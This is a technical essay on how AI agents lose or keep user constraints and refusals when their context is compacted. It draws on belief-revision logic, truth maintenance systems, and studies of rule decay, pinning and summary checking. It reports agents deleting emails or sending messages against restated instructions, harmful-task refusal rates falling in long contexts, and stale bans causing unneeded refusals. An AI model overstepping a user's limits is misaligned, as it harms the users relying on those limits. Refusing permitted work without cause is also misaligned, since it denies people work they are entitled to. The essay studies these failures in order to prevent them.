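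This happens with any memory. Suppose the assistant forgets a term and its memory still implies r. Because the memory has no information about that term, it must imply r both with the term replaced by true and with the term replaced by false. Replacing a with false turns r into "if the address is external, sending is not permitted", a ban that no approval can lift. Replacing e with true gives "without approval, sending is not permitted", which would also apply to internal addresses. Replacing m with true gives "the address is not external, or the user has approved", which is wrong here. The assistant therefore either loses the rule or ends up with something stronger that the user never said.

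A working rule for developers is that, while a constraint is in force, the agent must keep the terms for its trigger (an external address), the action it governs (sending) and its release condition (the user's approval). When the constraint ends, the agent may forget these terms unless another active constraint uses them. For example, it would have to keep the term "external" if the ban on sending drafts to external addresses were still in force.

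A developer should also keep the assistant from forgetting the terms that relevant new information will use. Suppose the assistant recognises external addresses by their domain name. If it forgets everything about domain names, it still knows that the lawyer's address is external, because that conclusion doesn't mention domain names. But it can't classify the next address it sees, because nothing in its memory connects the domain name to the rule.

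### A smaller vocabulary

Boole's formula does not work in every logic. Zhang and Zhou give the example of an agent that does not know whether q is true. Replacing q with "true" in that statement implies that the agent doesn't know that true is true, which is absurd, and replacing q with "false" gives an equally absurd result. The formula therefore yields a contradiction, although forgetting q should never make a consistent memory inconsistent. The same problem would arise with a line such as "I don't know whether the user has approved".

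Delgrande therefore treats the formula as one way of computing the result and defines forgetting itself as a reduction of vocabulary. If Γ is the memory, P the set of terms to forget and L the set of all sentences that avoid those terms, then

F(Γ, P) = Cn(Γ) ∩ L

After forgetting, the agent keeps every sentence that follows from its memory and doesn't mention a forgotten term. This definition applies to any logic that specifies what follows from what.

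According to Delgrande, forgetting differs from contraction mainly in that it reduces what the agent can express, whereas contraction changes what the agent believes about the world. In the menu example, contracting by "there is fish" changes nothing because nobody believed there was fish, but forgetting "fish" deletes the rule about it.

Forgetting is a poor way to correct a mistake. In Delgrande's example, an agent believes that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers, but because of climate change they now arrive when the blackcurrant flowers. If the agent forgets hummingbirds to correct this belief, it also loses what it knew about their size and colour. Similarly, an assistant that forgot the term "approval" because one approval was recorded wrongly would damage every rule that depends on approval.

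Forgetting is better suited than contraction to the client who wants the firm to delete a cancer diagnosis. Under the recovery postulate, contraction left behind the conditional "if the client is ill, the client has cancer". Forgetting the term "cancer" cannot leave that conditional, because the new memory has no information about cancer. But it keeps every consequence that can be stated without that term, so if the old memory implied that the client has chemotherapy on Mondays, that stays. The developer therefore has to list the related terms to be forgotten as well.

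Forgetting a subject can require removing more than the terms for it, as in a card game that Zhang and Zhou use to study bounded memory. Five cards numbered 1 to 5 lie face down, and the player may hold only two at a time. A player who discards a card forgets its number, and from then on considers it possible that one of the face-down cards has that number. Forgetting only the terms for the discarded card would not produce this effect, because the player would still remember that "none of the other cards is a 1", which does not mention that card.

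### Forgetting a sentence

A developer may want the same guarantees when an agent forgets a particular sentence and keeps its vocabulary. Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, translated the properties of Delgrande's operation into postulates for sentences. Three of them are enough to cause trouble:

- If p implies q, forgetting q and then p has the same result as forgetting p.
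- Forgetting "p or q" has the same result as forgetting p and then q.
- After the agent forgets p, p no longer follows, unless it is a logical truth.

Each of these looks harmless, but together they destroy the whole memory:

1. "p and q" implies p. By the first postulate, forgetting p and then "p and q" is the same as forgetting "p and q".
2. By the second, it is also the same as forgetting "p, or both p and q", which is equivalent to p. Forgetting "p and q" is therefore the same as forgetting p.
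3. The same argument works for q, so forgetting p and forgetting q have the same result, whatever p and q are.
4. By the third postulate, that result implies neither p nor q. Since this holds for any two sentences, only logical truths are left.

An assistant that followed these postulates would lose the approval rule when told to forget the time of a meeting.

Becker and colleagues agree with Delgrande that contraction is essentially different from reducing a vocabulary. Delgrande reserves the word "forgetting" for vocabulary, while they want to use it for a wider range of mental processes. Whether the collapse is inevitable matters more to an agent's designer, and that depends on how one translates the properties. The doubtful step is using "or" for forgetting two things at once. Becker and colleagues chose it because an agent can forget "p and q" by losing just one of them, whereas losing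 "p or q" removes both.

In *Dependence in Propositional Logic*, Fang, Wan and colleagues (2018) started from Zhang and Zhou's four postulates and avoided the collapse. They defined what it means for one sentence to depend on another, and required forgetting to preserve exactly the consequences that do not depend on the forgotten sentence. Only one operation meets this requirement, and it does not change beliefs about unrelated subjects.

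However, the operation removes too much from the contract example. Forgetting ¬m leaves only e ∧ ¬a, so the assistant also loses the approval rule. Forgetting r is worse, because r contains all three terms and the assistant loses everything it knew about the address, the approval and the permission to send. Deleting only the line r from the belief base would have kept the other two lines.

### Forgetting whether something is the case

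An agent can also forget a fact but keep the vocabulary to express it. *Forgetting complex propositions* (Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes forgetting p from forgetting *whether* p. An agent that forgets p must consider it possible that p is false, while an agent that forgets whether p must consider both truth values possible.

Their method keeps the worlds the agent considers possible and adds two altered copies of them, one with p made false and one with p made true. If p is a basic sentence, this changes the agent's factual beliefs in the same way as variable forgetting. An assistant that forgets whether the user has approved is left with worlds 2 and 4, and therefore with the bare ban.

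If the assistant has merely lost track of the approval, a better memory would be {e, r}, because the assistant would then know to find out. Deleting the line ¬a from the belief base produces this memory, but forgetting whether a is true does not, because it preserves ¬m.

Compound sentences such as r are harder, because there may be several ways to make them true or false. The rule r is false only if the address is external, the user has not approved and sending is permitted, so one copy contains world 3. For the other copy, the method makes one of these conditions fail. Starting from world 4, there are three options: make the address internal (world 8), make the user approve (world 2), or leave sending forbidden (world 4 again). In Fernández–Duque and colleagues' logic, a statement about what holds after forgetting is true only if it holds for every such option.

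This means that adding a forgotten sentence back does not always restore the memory. If the assistant forgets whether r is in force and the user then confirms that it is, that rules out world 3. If the other copy contained world 4, the assistant recovers every belief. If it contained world 8, the assistant recovers the rule but no longer knows whether the address is external. If it contained world 2, the assistant recovers the rule but no longer knows whether the user has approved.

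For a single term, recovery depends on what the agent knew before forgetting. An assistant that believed ¬a, forgot a and then learns ¬a again is back in world 4 with all its old beliefs. But if it stored only e and r, forgot a and then learns ¬a, it does not get the rule back. With its old memory, it would have concluded from ¬a that it should not send the contract.

It also matters whether the agent knows that something is missing. Eiter and Kern-Isberner describe work by Hans van Ditmarsch and colleagues, who distinguish between becoming ignorant of a fact and becoming unaware of it. An ignorant agent knows that it doesn't know the fact, while an unaware agent no longer has the term for it. The assistant can ask the user about the approval only if it is ignorant rather than unaware.

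### When forgetting makes the memory longer

Boole's formula doubles the number of copies of the memory with each term it removes, so removing ten terms can produce 1,024 copies. Simplifying the result often shortens it a great deal, but not always. Suppose an assistant has ten lines such as "payslips are confidential" and ten such as "do not email confidential files". To forget the term "confidential", it has to combine each of the first ten with each of the second, replacing the 20 lines with 100 such as "do not email payslips".

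No cleverer method can avoid such growth in general. Eiter and Kern-Isberner explain this with the extreme case in which the agent forgets every term. The result is "true" if the original memory was consistent and "false" if it was not. If the memory stayed reasonably short at every step and could be simplified quickly along the way, forgetting every term would be a fast test for consistency. Most computer scientists believe no such test exists, because it would imply P = NP.

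Forgetting is harder in richer languages. In two well-known description logics, which describe categories and the relations between them, the smallest exact result can be triply exponential in the size of the original. Sometimes the language cannot express the result at all, as with the robot's updated description in the situation calculus. According to Eiter and Kern-Isberner, practical systems for description logics compute only approximations, which lose part of the guarantee.

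Delgrande points out that a program can use the result without writing it out. If a question avoids the forgotten terms, the program can put it to the original memory and get the same answer. This is useful for hiding a subject from certain users, but it saves no space because the original memory has to stay.

The more lines a term connects, the more lines it takes to replace it. "Fish" on the menu connects nothing, so its rule disappears. "Confidential" links many kinds of file to many prohibitions, and stating those links without the word takes 100 lines. The terms that take the most lines to replace are therefore often ones that constraints rely on, which is another reason to keep them.

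### Rules with exceptions

People usually give instructions with an "unless" in them. Under the contract rule used so far, the assistant needs the line ¬a before it can conclude that it may not send the contract. A more natural rule is "do not email external addresses unless the user has approved", where the ban applies as long as no approval is on record. *Answer set programming* is a logic for such rules. From a set of rules, it computes one or more answer sets, which are lists of conclusions that the rules jointly support.

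In this logic, new information can cancel an old conclusion, and two memories that lead to the same conclusions now may lead to different ones after the next message. Eiter and Kern-Isberner compare "go to the pub if you are thirsty, unless it is Sunday" with "go to the pub if you are thirsty and it is the weekend". With no further facts, neither rule leads to any conclusion. Once the agent learns that it is thirsty, it can conclude that it should go to the pub from the first rule but not from the second.

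Researchers have proposed many ways to forget a term here but have not settled on one. Two early methods have opposite effects on the contract. Strong forgetting deletes every rule that mentions approval, even in an "unless" clause, so the ban on emailing external addresses disappears. Weak forgetting deletes only the "unless" clause, so the ban remains and approval can no longer lift it.

A reasonable demand on any method is *strong persistence*. Whatever rules someone adds later, provided they don't mention the forgotten terms, the memory should have the same answer sets as it would have had without forgetting, apart from the forgotten terms. Ordinary logic always meets this demand, by the argument about later information above. Ricardo Gonçalves, Matthias Knorr and João Leite proved in 2016 that answer set programming sometimes cannot. Eiter and Kern-Isberner give their example in abstract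 letters, but it could concern the choice of a lawyer:

- The London lawyer handles the contract unless the Paris lawyer does.
- The Paris lawyer handles it unless the London lawyer does.
- If the London lawyer handles it, the assistant prepares an English version.
- If the Paris lawyer handles it, the assistant prepares a French version.

There are two answer sets, one with London and English and one with Paris and French. If the assistant forgets which lawyer handles the contract and keeps only the languages, the obvious replacement is "English unless French, and French unless English", which also has two answer sets, one for each language.

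Then the user adds that a version in either language requires one in the other. Under the original rules, the assistant prepares both versions, whichever lawyer handles the contract. The replacement has no answer set, because it supports an English version only if there is no French one, and the new instruction rules that out. Other replacements fail on other additions, and the proof shows that no set of rules for the two languages behaves correctly in every case.

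The assistant therefore has to keep the terms for the lawyers, even if nobody asks about them again, or accept that some later instruction will have the wrong effect. The working rule about triggers, actions and release conditions does not identify terms like these, because the choice of lawyer is not part of any constraint.

### How close a text summary comes

Delgrande mentions summarising a knowledge base as a possible use of forgetting, and a language model that summarises a session leaves out whole subjects. But the model's summary breaks the postulates in several ways. For example, a guessed next step violates both weakening and inclusion.

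Losing a constraint usually violates positive persistence. A summary of the inbox session almost has to use the words "email" and "delete", so its vocabulary can still express "do not delete any emails yet", and exact forgetting would have kept that instruction. Even if the assistant had forgotten the term for the user's go-ahead, it would have kept an unconditional ban on deleting, as long as its memory had recorded that no go-ahead had come. Such a ban could last too long, but for an agent that can destroy things, that is a much smaller problem than having no ban.

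Unlike forgetting, summarizing also involves what Eiter and Kern-Isberner call abstraction. An agent that forgets white wine can no longer say anything about it, while one that abstracts merges red and white wine into "wine". Similarly, the summary line "several requests for access were denied" merges the individual denials.

Finally, in logic, a memory that has forgotten approval contains no information about approval, but a language model whose summary omits the subject still has what it learned in training about how approvals usually work in offices. When approval comes up again, the model may fill the gap with the usual practice. If colleagues can approve such things in most offices, the assistant may accept "Fine by me, send it" from a colleague, although this user reserved the decision for themselves.

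## Carrying refusals and their reasons forward

Suppose a colleague writes "Fine by me, send it" about something the assistant has already declined to send. Whether a summary must mention that refusal depends on what "refused" means. The word can refer to an event in the conversation, the rule the assistant was applying, the user's denial of permission, or a judgment the assistant based on evidence it has since discarded.

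### Four things called a refusal

The summary can leave out the fact that the assistant declined in message 3 if the assistant's memory still contains e (the address is external), ¬a (the user has not approved) and the approval rule r, because it will then decline again when someone asks. A refusal partway through a task is an exception. If the assistant had put the contract in a shared folder before declining to email the link, it needs to know that the file is still there.

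An agent cannot work out the rule behind a refusal from the event alone. "Declined to send the contract to the lawyer" could follow from a rule about contracts, lawyers or outside addresses, so the summary has to keep the rule itself.

A denial of permission is more than a missing approval. Suppose the assistant asks whether it may send the contract, and the user answers, "No, not this version." This refusal doesn't follow from the approval rule r, and it would still apply if the user dropped that rule the next day. The summary has to keep the denial, who gave it and which version it covers.

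An agent's judgments are the hardest part of its history to replace. Suppose the assistant read a long message that appeared to come from the lawyer, noticed that the bank details differed from those on file, and decided not to pay the attached invoice. Compaction then drops the message. A later request to pay the invoice looks ordinary, and the assistant can't reach the same decision from what is left. The compacted history must therefore include the decision, preferably with the reasons for it.

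| What "refused" means | What the memory must keep | What ends the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant declined in message 3 | Nothing extra, if e, ¬a and r survive | The user approves |
| The approval rule applies | The rule, with its full scope | The user approves the email in question or withdraws the rule |
| The user said, "No, not this version" | The denial, its author and the version | The user changes their mind or supplies a new version |
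| The invoice looked fraudulent | The verdict and a note of its grounds | The lawyer confirms the bank details by phone |

The memory needs the last column, the release condition, in every case.

### Whether a belief may outlive its reason

Belief revision theorists have debated a more general form of this problem. On the *foundations* view, a reasoner should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the *coherence* view, a reasoner may keep a belief as long as it fits with the reasoner's other beliefs, whatever its origin. Doyle (1992) compares the two views in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* and defends recording reasons.

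Doyle had built the best-known example of the foundations view in 1979, a program called a *truth maintenance system*. It stores reasons separately from beliefs, and each reason has an in-list, an out-list and a conclusion. The program must accept the conclusion if it holds everything on the in-list and nothing on the out-list. For the contract, a reason could look like this:

- In-list: the address is external; the approval rule is in force
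- Out-list: the user has approved
- Conclusion: do not send the contract

When the user approves, this reason stops applying, and the program drops the conclusion unless another reason supports it. The out-list works as a release condition. Like "unless" in answer set programming, it makes a separate line ¬a unnecessary.

Every belief must also have a non-circular argument supporting it. This rules out a loop that summaries could easily create, in which the assistant must not send the contract because it refused before, and it refused before because it must not send the contract.

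The program handles contradictions less well. Suppose a colleague writes, "That one is cleared to go", and the assistant accepts that sending is permitted. Once the conflict with the refusal is flagged, the program searches for an assumption and defeats it by adding a reason to believe something on its out-list. The only item on that list is the user's approval, so the assistant would infer an approval that nobody gave, as it did with the entrenchment ranking.

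Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman preferred the coherence view. Harman pointed to experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something, and often kept the belief after its original evidence had been discredited. He thought a person may go on believing something until there is a particular reason to stop. Doyle quotes Gärdenfors as saying that "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". Since reasons seldom fail, most beliefs whose reasons have been forgotten are still justified.

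That is doubtful for refusals, though it may be true of beliefs in general. A firm that requires approvals expects them to be given, so the reason for refusing will often stop applying within hours. The argument that recording reasons takes too much effort also looks weaker for agents, since the agent in the *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* experiment needed fewer checks when it recorded them.

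In *The dynamics of belief systems*, Gärdenfors (1992) introduces contraction with an example of a failed reason. A measuring instrument turns out to be malfunctioning, so we must give up the beliefs that rested on it. But to do so, we have to remember which beliefs those were.

Gärdenfors hoped that an entrenchment ranking could supply this information. Under a definition by Wolfgang Spohn, p is a reason for q if giving up p means giving up q too. With the scores used earlier for the contract, e, ¬a and r are all reasons for ¬m (sending is not permitted), which is correct. But ¬m is also a reason for ¬a, so the ranking does not show which belief depends on the other. Gärdenfors acknowledged that the definition allows such circles. Doyle adds that the definition can miss a reason when a belief has two independent ones, because giving up either leaves the belief in place.

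Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further than Doyle and argue that no theory of belief revision can work from beliefs and their logical relations alone, without the arguments behind them. But *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, which suggests that choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience. The equivalence is little help after a compaction that has dropped both the recorded reasons and the ranking.

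### A refusal without its reason

Suppose the summary keeps "do not send the contract" and nothing else about the matter. On the foundations view, the assistant should give up the refusal because it has lost its support, and might then send the contract without approval. On the coherence view, the refusal stands, but it also stands after the user approves, like the bare bans in earlier examples. For most agents, an unnecessary refusal is the less harmful error because the user can complain about it, whereas nobody can recall a sent email.

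Doyle describes a way to avoid the choice by reproducing Harman's principle inside a truth maintenance system. Each belief gets a reason with an empty in-list and one item on the out-list, "this belief has been directly challenged". The belief then needs no support and is kept until somebody challenges it.

A refusal shouldn't end whenever someone challenges it, because a colleague's "Why not?" would then be enough. A developer can instead put the release condition, the user's approval, on the out-list. The refusal then survives the loss of its original reason and still ends when the user approves. A summary that can't keep the reason should probably keep at least the refusal and its release condition.

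### When one of two reasons fails

The assistant may have had two reasons for refusing to send the contract, such as the approval rule and a rule that drafts may not leave the firm. If the user then approves the contract, the rule about drafts still forbids sending it. A truth maintenance system handles this correctly because it keeps a conclusion as long as any reason for it remains, but language models often get it wrong.

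Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten downloadable models. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody does. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

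All ten models answered the original question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Writing a short explanation before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Some of the explanations show that the model mistook the candidate's loss of priority for a reason to exclude that candidate.

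The same gap appeared in two sets of logic problems. When the answer should stay the same, accuracy was 31% on one set and 29% on the other, compared with 81% and 42% when it should change. The gap was reversed on an event-tracking task, where accuracy was 65% when the answer should stay the same and 56% when it should change. Models also differed a great deal. On the candidates task, Llama-3.1-8B kept the correct answer 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17%.

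Asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in the "stay" cases by 3.2 percentage points on average. Further training on the same kind of task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, but models trained on the candidates task improved by only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks. Park and colleagues therefore leave open whether the training taught the models to reassess evidence or just to recognise the pattern.

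None of these tasks involved a refusal or a compaction, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the percentages won't carry over to a current office assistant. The error is still worrying, because a model that drops a conclusion when one reason for it ends, even though others still hold, will drop refusals too early. It would be safer to store each reason for a refusal as its own entry, with its own release condition, and have ordinary software check whether any remain.

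### Prohibitions in long conversations

Most refusals apply a prohibition, and prohibitions may be harder for models to keep following than positive instructions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model read a policy file with eight rules at the start, then helped debug a web application. Three of the rules required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and the other five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against the rules.

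Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time. It avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Adding 20 tool descriptions unrelated to the rules, about 10,000 tokens, cut the turn 5 figure to 50%.

This supports a general difference less strongly than the paper's title suggests. At turn 25, the same model still avoided "however" in every report and the first person in 97%. Apart from the ban on bullet points, compliance had fallen sharply only for the ban on code blocks, to 53%, and technical reports tend to use both. Qwen 3.5 followed a positive instruction, to end its reports with a required marker, less than half the time, while Gemma 4 31B followed practically every rule throughout. Gamage reports results for individual rules from only four models, including these three. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage did not test whether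 compliance with a rule against revealing passwords would decline in the same way.

One of Gamage's explanations bears on what a summary should contain. When a model obeys a positive instruction, the result appears in the conversation as an example it can copy later, but obeying a prohibition leaves no visible example. Gamage could not separate this effect from the growing distance between the model and the policy file. If the effect is real, a short record that the assistant declined to send the contract because there was no approval would provide such an example. That is a reason to keep the refusal in the summary even when logic doesn't require it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

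### Refusals that come from training

Some refusals don't need to be recorded in memory. In Chen's experiment, the general safety norms that models learn in training survived compaction much better than company rules did. Training stores what a model learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and compaction changes only the text. In terms of the table above, the weights preserve the rule, and the request usually supplies the facts.

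A summary can omit the fact that a refusal depends on. Suppose a user mentions that a former partner has a restraining order against them, and later asks for that person's new address. The model refuses. If the summary drops the remark about the restraining order, the next request for the address looks like any other search for an old acquaintance. The model still has the trained rule but not the fact that triggers it, so the summary must keep either that fact or the decision to refuse.

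Trained refusals can also change as the context gets longer, even if nothing has been removed. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks with simulated tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random text after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. Its final rate is 10% in the paper's abstract but half the original level in the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

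Some of these changes don't concern safety. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks had dropped from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's had dropped to zero, so a model may have refused because it had lost track of what to do. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They also found a few cases where the agent refused only after it had started work, and the summary has to record these refusals.

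Newer models show a similar effect with questions that contain a false assumption. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of them with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% with 128,000. Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% with 512,000. These are not safety refusals, so a line such as "the assistant declined" is poor evidence that anything was forbidden, since the assistant may have declined just because the context was long.

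### Three memories of the lawyer's contract

Later requests show the difference between these ways of remembering. Suppose one assistant keeps only a ban on sending the contract to the lawyer, which is what remains after it forgets the term for approval. Another keeps the rule with its facts, {e, ¬a, r}. A third keeps the full record, including what the refusal covers, who can lift it and the promise to ask again. The user first repeats the request, then approves the email to the lawyer and repeats the request, and finally asks for the contract to be sent to an accountant at another firm.

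| Request | Bare ban | Rule with facts | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it to the lawyer | Declines, but can't say what would change that | Declines and asks for approval | Declines and mentions that it is waiting for approval |
| Send it to the lawyer, after approval | Still declines | Sends it | Sends it and closes the refusal |
| Send it to the accountant | Sends it | Sends it | Asks for approval |

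Without its reason, the ban is too strict on the second request because it has no exception, and too lax on the third because it covers only one recipient. A language model might guess that the user's approval overrides the ban. That guess would be correct in this case, but wrong if the ban had come from the legal department.

The rule with its facts fails on the third request because the sentence a means "the user has approved" without specifying what. Once a is true, the rule no longer forbids any outside email. The full record avoids this because its release condition requires approval of the specific email being sent.

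Most of the full record's advantage therefore comes from its scope and release condition. The history of who asked and when helps only with the first request, where it saves the user from answering the same question twice, so a developer who is short of space can drop it and lose little.

### Stored refusals that were mistakes

One objection is that a memory that keeps refusals also keeps the mistaken ones. The assistant may have misread the lawyer's address, or declined only because its context was very long. If it forgot the refusal, it would consider the next request afresh and might get it right. Doyle calls the assumption that believing more is always better "occasionally dubious", and a mistaken refusal is a good example of a belief an agent would be better off without.

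But forgetting refusals also lets a persistent user retry a harmful request until one attempt works. If an agent refuses the request with probability 0.8 each time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A model tends to treat similar requests alike, so real attempts are not independent and the true figure is probably lower.

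Recording the reasons for refusals helps with both problems. If the memory contains "declined because the address search listed this address as external", and a later search lists the address as internal, the reason no longer holds and neither does the refusal. If the memory contains only the refusal, nobody can tell that it depended on an address, so the mistake stays hidden. The objection is therefore much stronger against storing refusals alone than against storing them with their reasons.

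Once the evidence is gone, the assistant cannot check its old verdict on the invoice. It should not count the verdict as new evidence each time it reads the summary, because that would be circular support, which a truth maintenance system excludes. The assistant can ask for the evidence again. If the user forwards the message a second time, the assistant should judge the message itself and replace the old verdict with the new one.

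How readily an assistant should reconsider a refusal whose reason it has forgotten depends on what the action could damage. If it once declined to rename a folder, it can reconsider whenever someone asks, because a wrong decision is easy to reverse. If it declined to make a payment or email an outside address, it should wait until the condition for lifting the refusal is met. It will then refuse some permitted requests, and carrying many old refusals may make it more hesitant in general, so the developer has to test for unnecessary refusals as well as for forbidden actions.

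## Storing the protected commitments and checking the result

Marking a commitment as protected only helps if the software stores it where compaction can't damage it. The developer then has to test whether the agent still has the commitment after compaction and still acts on it.

### Where a commitment can live

| Place | What compaction does to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | A model rewrites it every round | The rule may disappear or change |
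| The system message | Most software leaves it alone | The developer usually writes it before the session starts |
| The start of the history | Some software keeps it word for word | It covers only what came early |
| A pinned list | The software inserts it again after each compaction | Someone has to put the right items on it |
| A file | Nothing | The agent has to open it |
| A structured store | Nothing | Something has to look up the right record |

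The summary is the least safe place to store a rule, even when the rule survives in it. Min and Chen report that Hermes, another agent system, puts a notice above every summary that reads "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". The notice helps keep the agent from following next steps that the summariser made up, but it applies equally to real instructions from the user. A developer who adds such a notice should keep standing rules outside the summary.

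In Chen's tests, a rule in the system message was safe, but compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points when the rule was stored in the agent's memory. The system message is therefore a good place for company policy. It suits the contract example less well, because the user states the approval rule during the session. Software could copy the rule into the system message, but the user's remark would then have the developer's authority.

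Keeping the start of the history also worked. Chen compared four ways of compacting and found violations in 38% of runs when the software kept only the latest messages, 36% with hierarchical summaries, 26% with ordinary summaries and 0% when it kept the oldest turn. But the rule always came early in these tests. In the contract example, keeping the oldest turn would save the approval rule from message 1 but could lose a later "No, not this version". Keeping only the latest messages is the worst choice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in all 20 runs with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that does this.

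A file or structured store survives any number of compactions. The agent doesn't have to remember to check it if the software reads the store and inserts the relevant entries into the context, which amounts to pinning them.

### Pinning

Under Chen's method, the software copies each rule into a list that the summariser never alters. After every compaction, it reinserts the list word for word and checks that the new context still implies the rules. The method requires no training or changes to the model. It brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It also worked with all four ways of compacting, and when the list held 15 rules besides the relevant one.

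To check whether pinning just made the agents refuse more often, Chen tested seven permitted actions, such as emailing an internal address or buying something below the spending limit. Three models completed 99% of these with pinning. When the rule was in the uncompacted history without pinning, they completed only 90% and refused the rest. Putting a short, explicit rule next to the request seems to help the agent see what it allows.

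By contrast, a prompt that labelled outside text as untrusted data did not help, because a label cannot restore a rule that the summary has dropped. The violation rate was 43% with this prompt and 40% without any defence.

Pinning protects a rule less well when text in the conversation is made to look like it came from the operator, so people should be able to revoke a pinned rule only through a channel that can't be faked from within the conversation.

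Chen's requests contained all the facts the agent needed, so compaction could affect the result only by removing the rule. In the contract example, the agent must also know from the history whether the user has approved. If the software pins only the approval rule and the summary wrongly records an approval, the agent will follow the rule and send the contract. The software should therefore pin the approval status too, and update it when the user approves or withdraws an approval.

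Agents also sometimes break rules they can see, as in the 13 inbox sessions where the agent deleted emails after the researchers had restated the instruction. For actions that nobody can undo, it is safer for the software to check the tool call too, for example by looking up the recipient and the approval before it sends an email. Chen points out that such enforcement systems rely on the constraint still being present when the agent acts, so they also need a protected copy of it.

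### Governed Evolving Memory

A structured store can do more than hold a list, because it can reject changes that break its rules. Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, propose a design of this kind called Governed Evolving Memory. They argue that ordinary databases only guarantee that individual records are correct, whereas an agent needs the whole memory to change correctly over time. A memory in their design consists of content, links between items, and policies that determine which changes are allowed. Four operators replace the usual create, read, update and delete:

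- *Ingestion* adds new information. If an item already has a value, the new one goes on top and the old one stays in the item's history.
- *Revision* merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and passes changes on to linked items.
- *Forgetting* reduces an item's influence in steps, from compressing its history to hiding it and finally archiving it.
- *Retrieval* answers a question and also raises the *salience* of whatever it read. Salience is a score that falls when nobody uses an item.

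The memory is correct if it meets six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Query soundness | Answers give the latest value that is not archived, unless someone asks about the past | After the user withdraws an approval, the answer is "not approved" |
| Transition soundness | Every change obeys the policies, and no replaced value returns as current | An old approval cannot come back during a clean-up |
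| Dependency consistency | A change to one item triggers a check of the items that depend on it | If the lawyer joins the firm, the software re-examines the refusal |
| Provenance preservation | Items that remain reachable keep a record of their sources | The record still shows who approved |
| Bounded active state | The active part stays within a set size, and archived items stay recoverable | Old email threads move to the archive |
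| Retrieval-induced adaptation | Every lookup updates an item's salience, and repeated lookups protect it from being demoted | A lawyer's address in daily use stays active |

A prototype called MemState works out what the memory would look like after a change, tests that version against the policies, and cancels the change if that version fails. A developer could protect the approval rule with a policy that rejects any forgetting step that would leave the rule inactive. Such a policy would check the result as well as the request, as shielded contraction also requires.

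The last two conditions don't suit constraints. An agent may look up the approval rule once a month and the location of a template every hour, so the rule's salience falls and the software archives it first. Someone could still recover the rule, but only if they knew to look for it. Protected items need to be exempt from this kind of forgetting.

Under query soundness, a query also returns the latest value, whoever supplied it. If the software files the colleague's "Fine by me" as a new value for the approval, that reply becomes the current answer, so the policies have to specify who may change which item. MemState also relies on a language model to file new information under the right heading. If the model files a withdrawal under a new heading, the old approval remains the latest value under the original one.

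Orogat and Mansour call MemState a feasibility sketch and report no measurements of how well it works. They also found no benchmark that records the correct current values, the items that each change should affect and the size of the active memory. The later *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) presents *StateChangeBench*, which at least tests how a memory is revised and what the agent does afterwards.

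### Checking a summary before the agent uses it

Some software tests each summary before replacing the history with it. OpenClaw checks that all five headings are there, that exact identifiers such as file paths have survived, and that the user's current task comes first among the open requests. If the summary fails, OpenClaw asks for another one and includes the reasons. If that fails too, it cancels the compaction and keeps the full history. Cancelling is sensible, but OpenClaw doesn't check for missing constraints, so a summary with the wrong rules under the heading "Constraints/Rules" would pass.

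*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) lets the agent continue with its full history while the summariser works, then checks the summary against the steps the agent took in that time. A language model judges whether the summary contains the facts and constraints those steps relied on, and whether it supports the same plan. Ordinarily, the agent stops while the summariser works and every later step depends on the summary, so the agent's behaviour can't reveal what the summary left out.

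In one of their examples, a user wanted calls to a function removed from one file and kept in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. An agent with the full history would have left the second file alone, so comparing its actions with those of an agent that has only the summary can expose the error.

Slipstream rejected 1% to 3.5% of summaries in web research and 5.4% to 8.5% in coding, then used the judge's diagnosis to repair them. Task success rates were 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary compaction. In a coding test, running the summariser in parallel without the check saved time but barely changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain comes from the check.

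The window is short, however. The agent completes about two steps in web research and four in coding while the summariser works. Chen and colleagues found that this is usually enough, because 97% of the errors in web research appeared at the first step and 88% of those in coding appeared within three. But they counted errors that disrupted the current task. If the assistant spends its next four steps formatting a table, Slipstream will accept a summary that omits the rule about outside email, because none of those steps depend on it. A developer could use the waiting time to test for such omissions, by giving a few requests, such as "Send the contract to the lawyer", to one copy of the agent with the full history and another with only the summary, then comparing their answers.

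### Recall of the listed items

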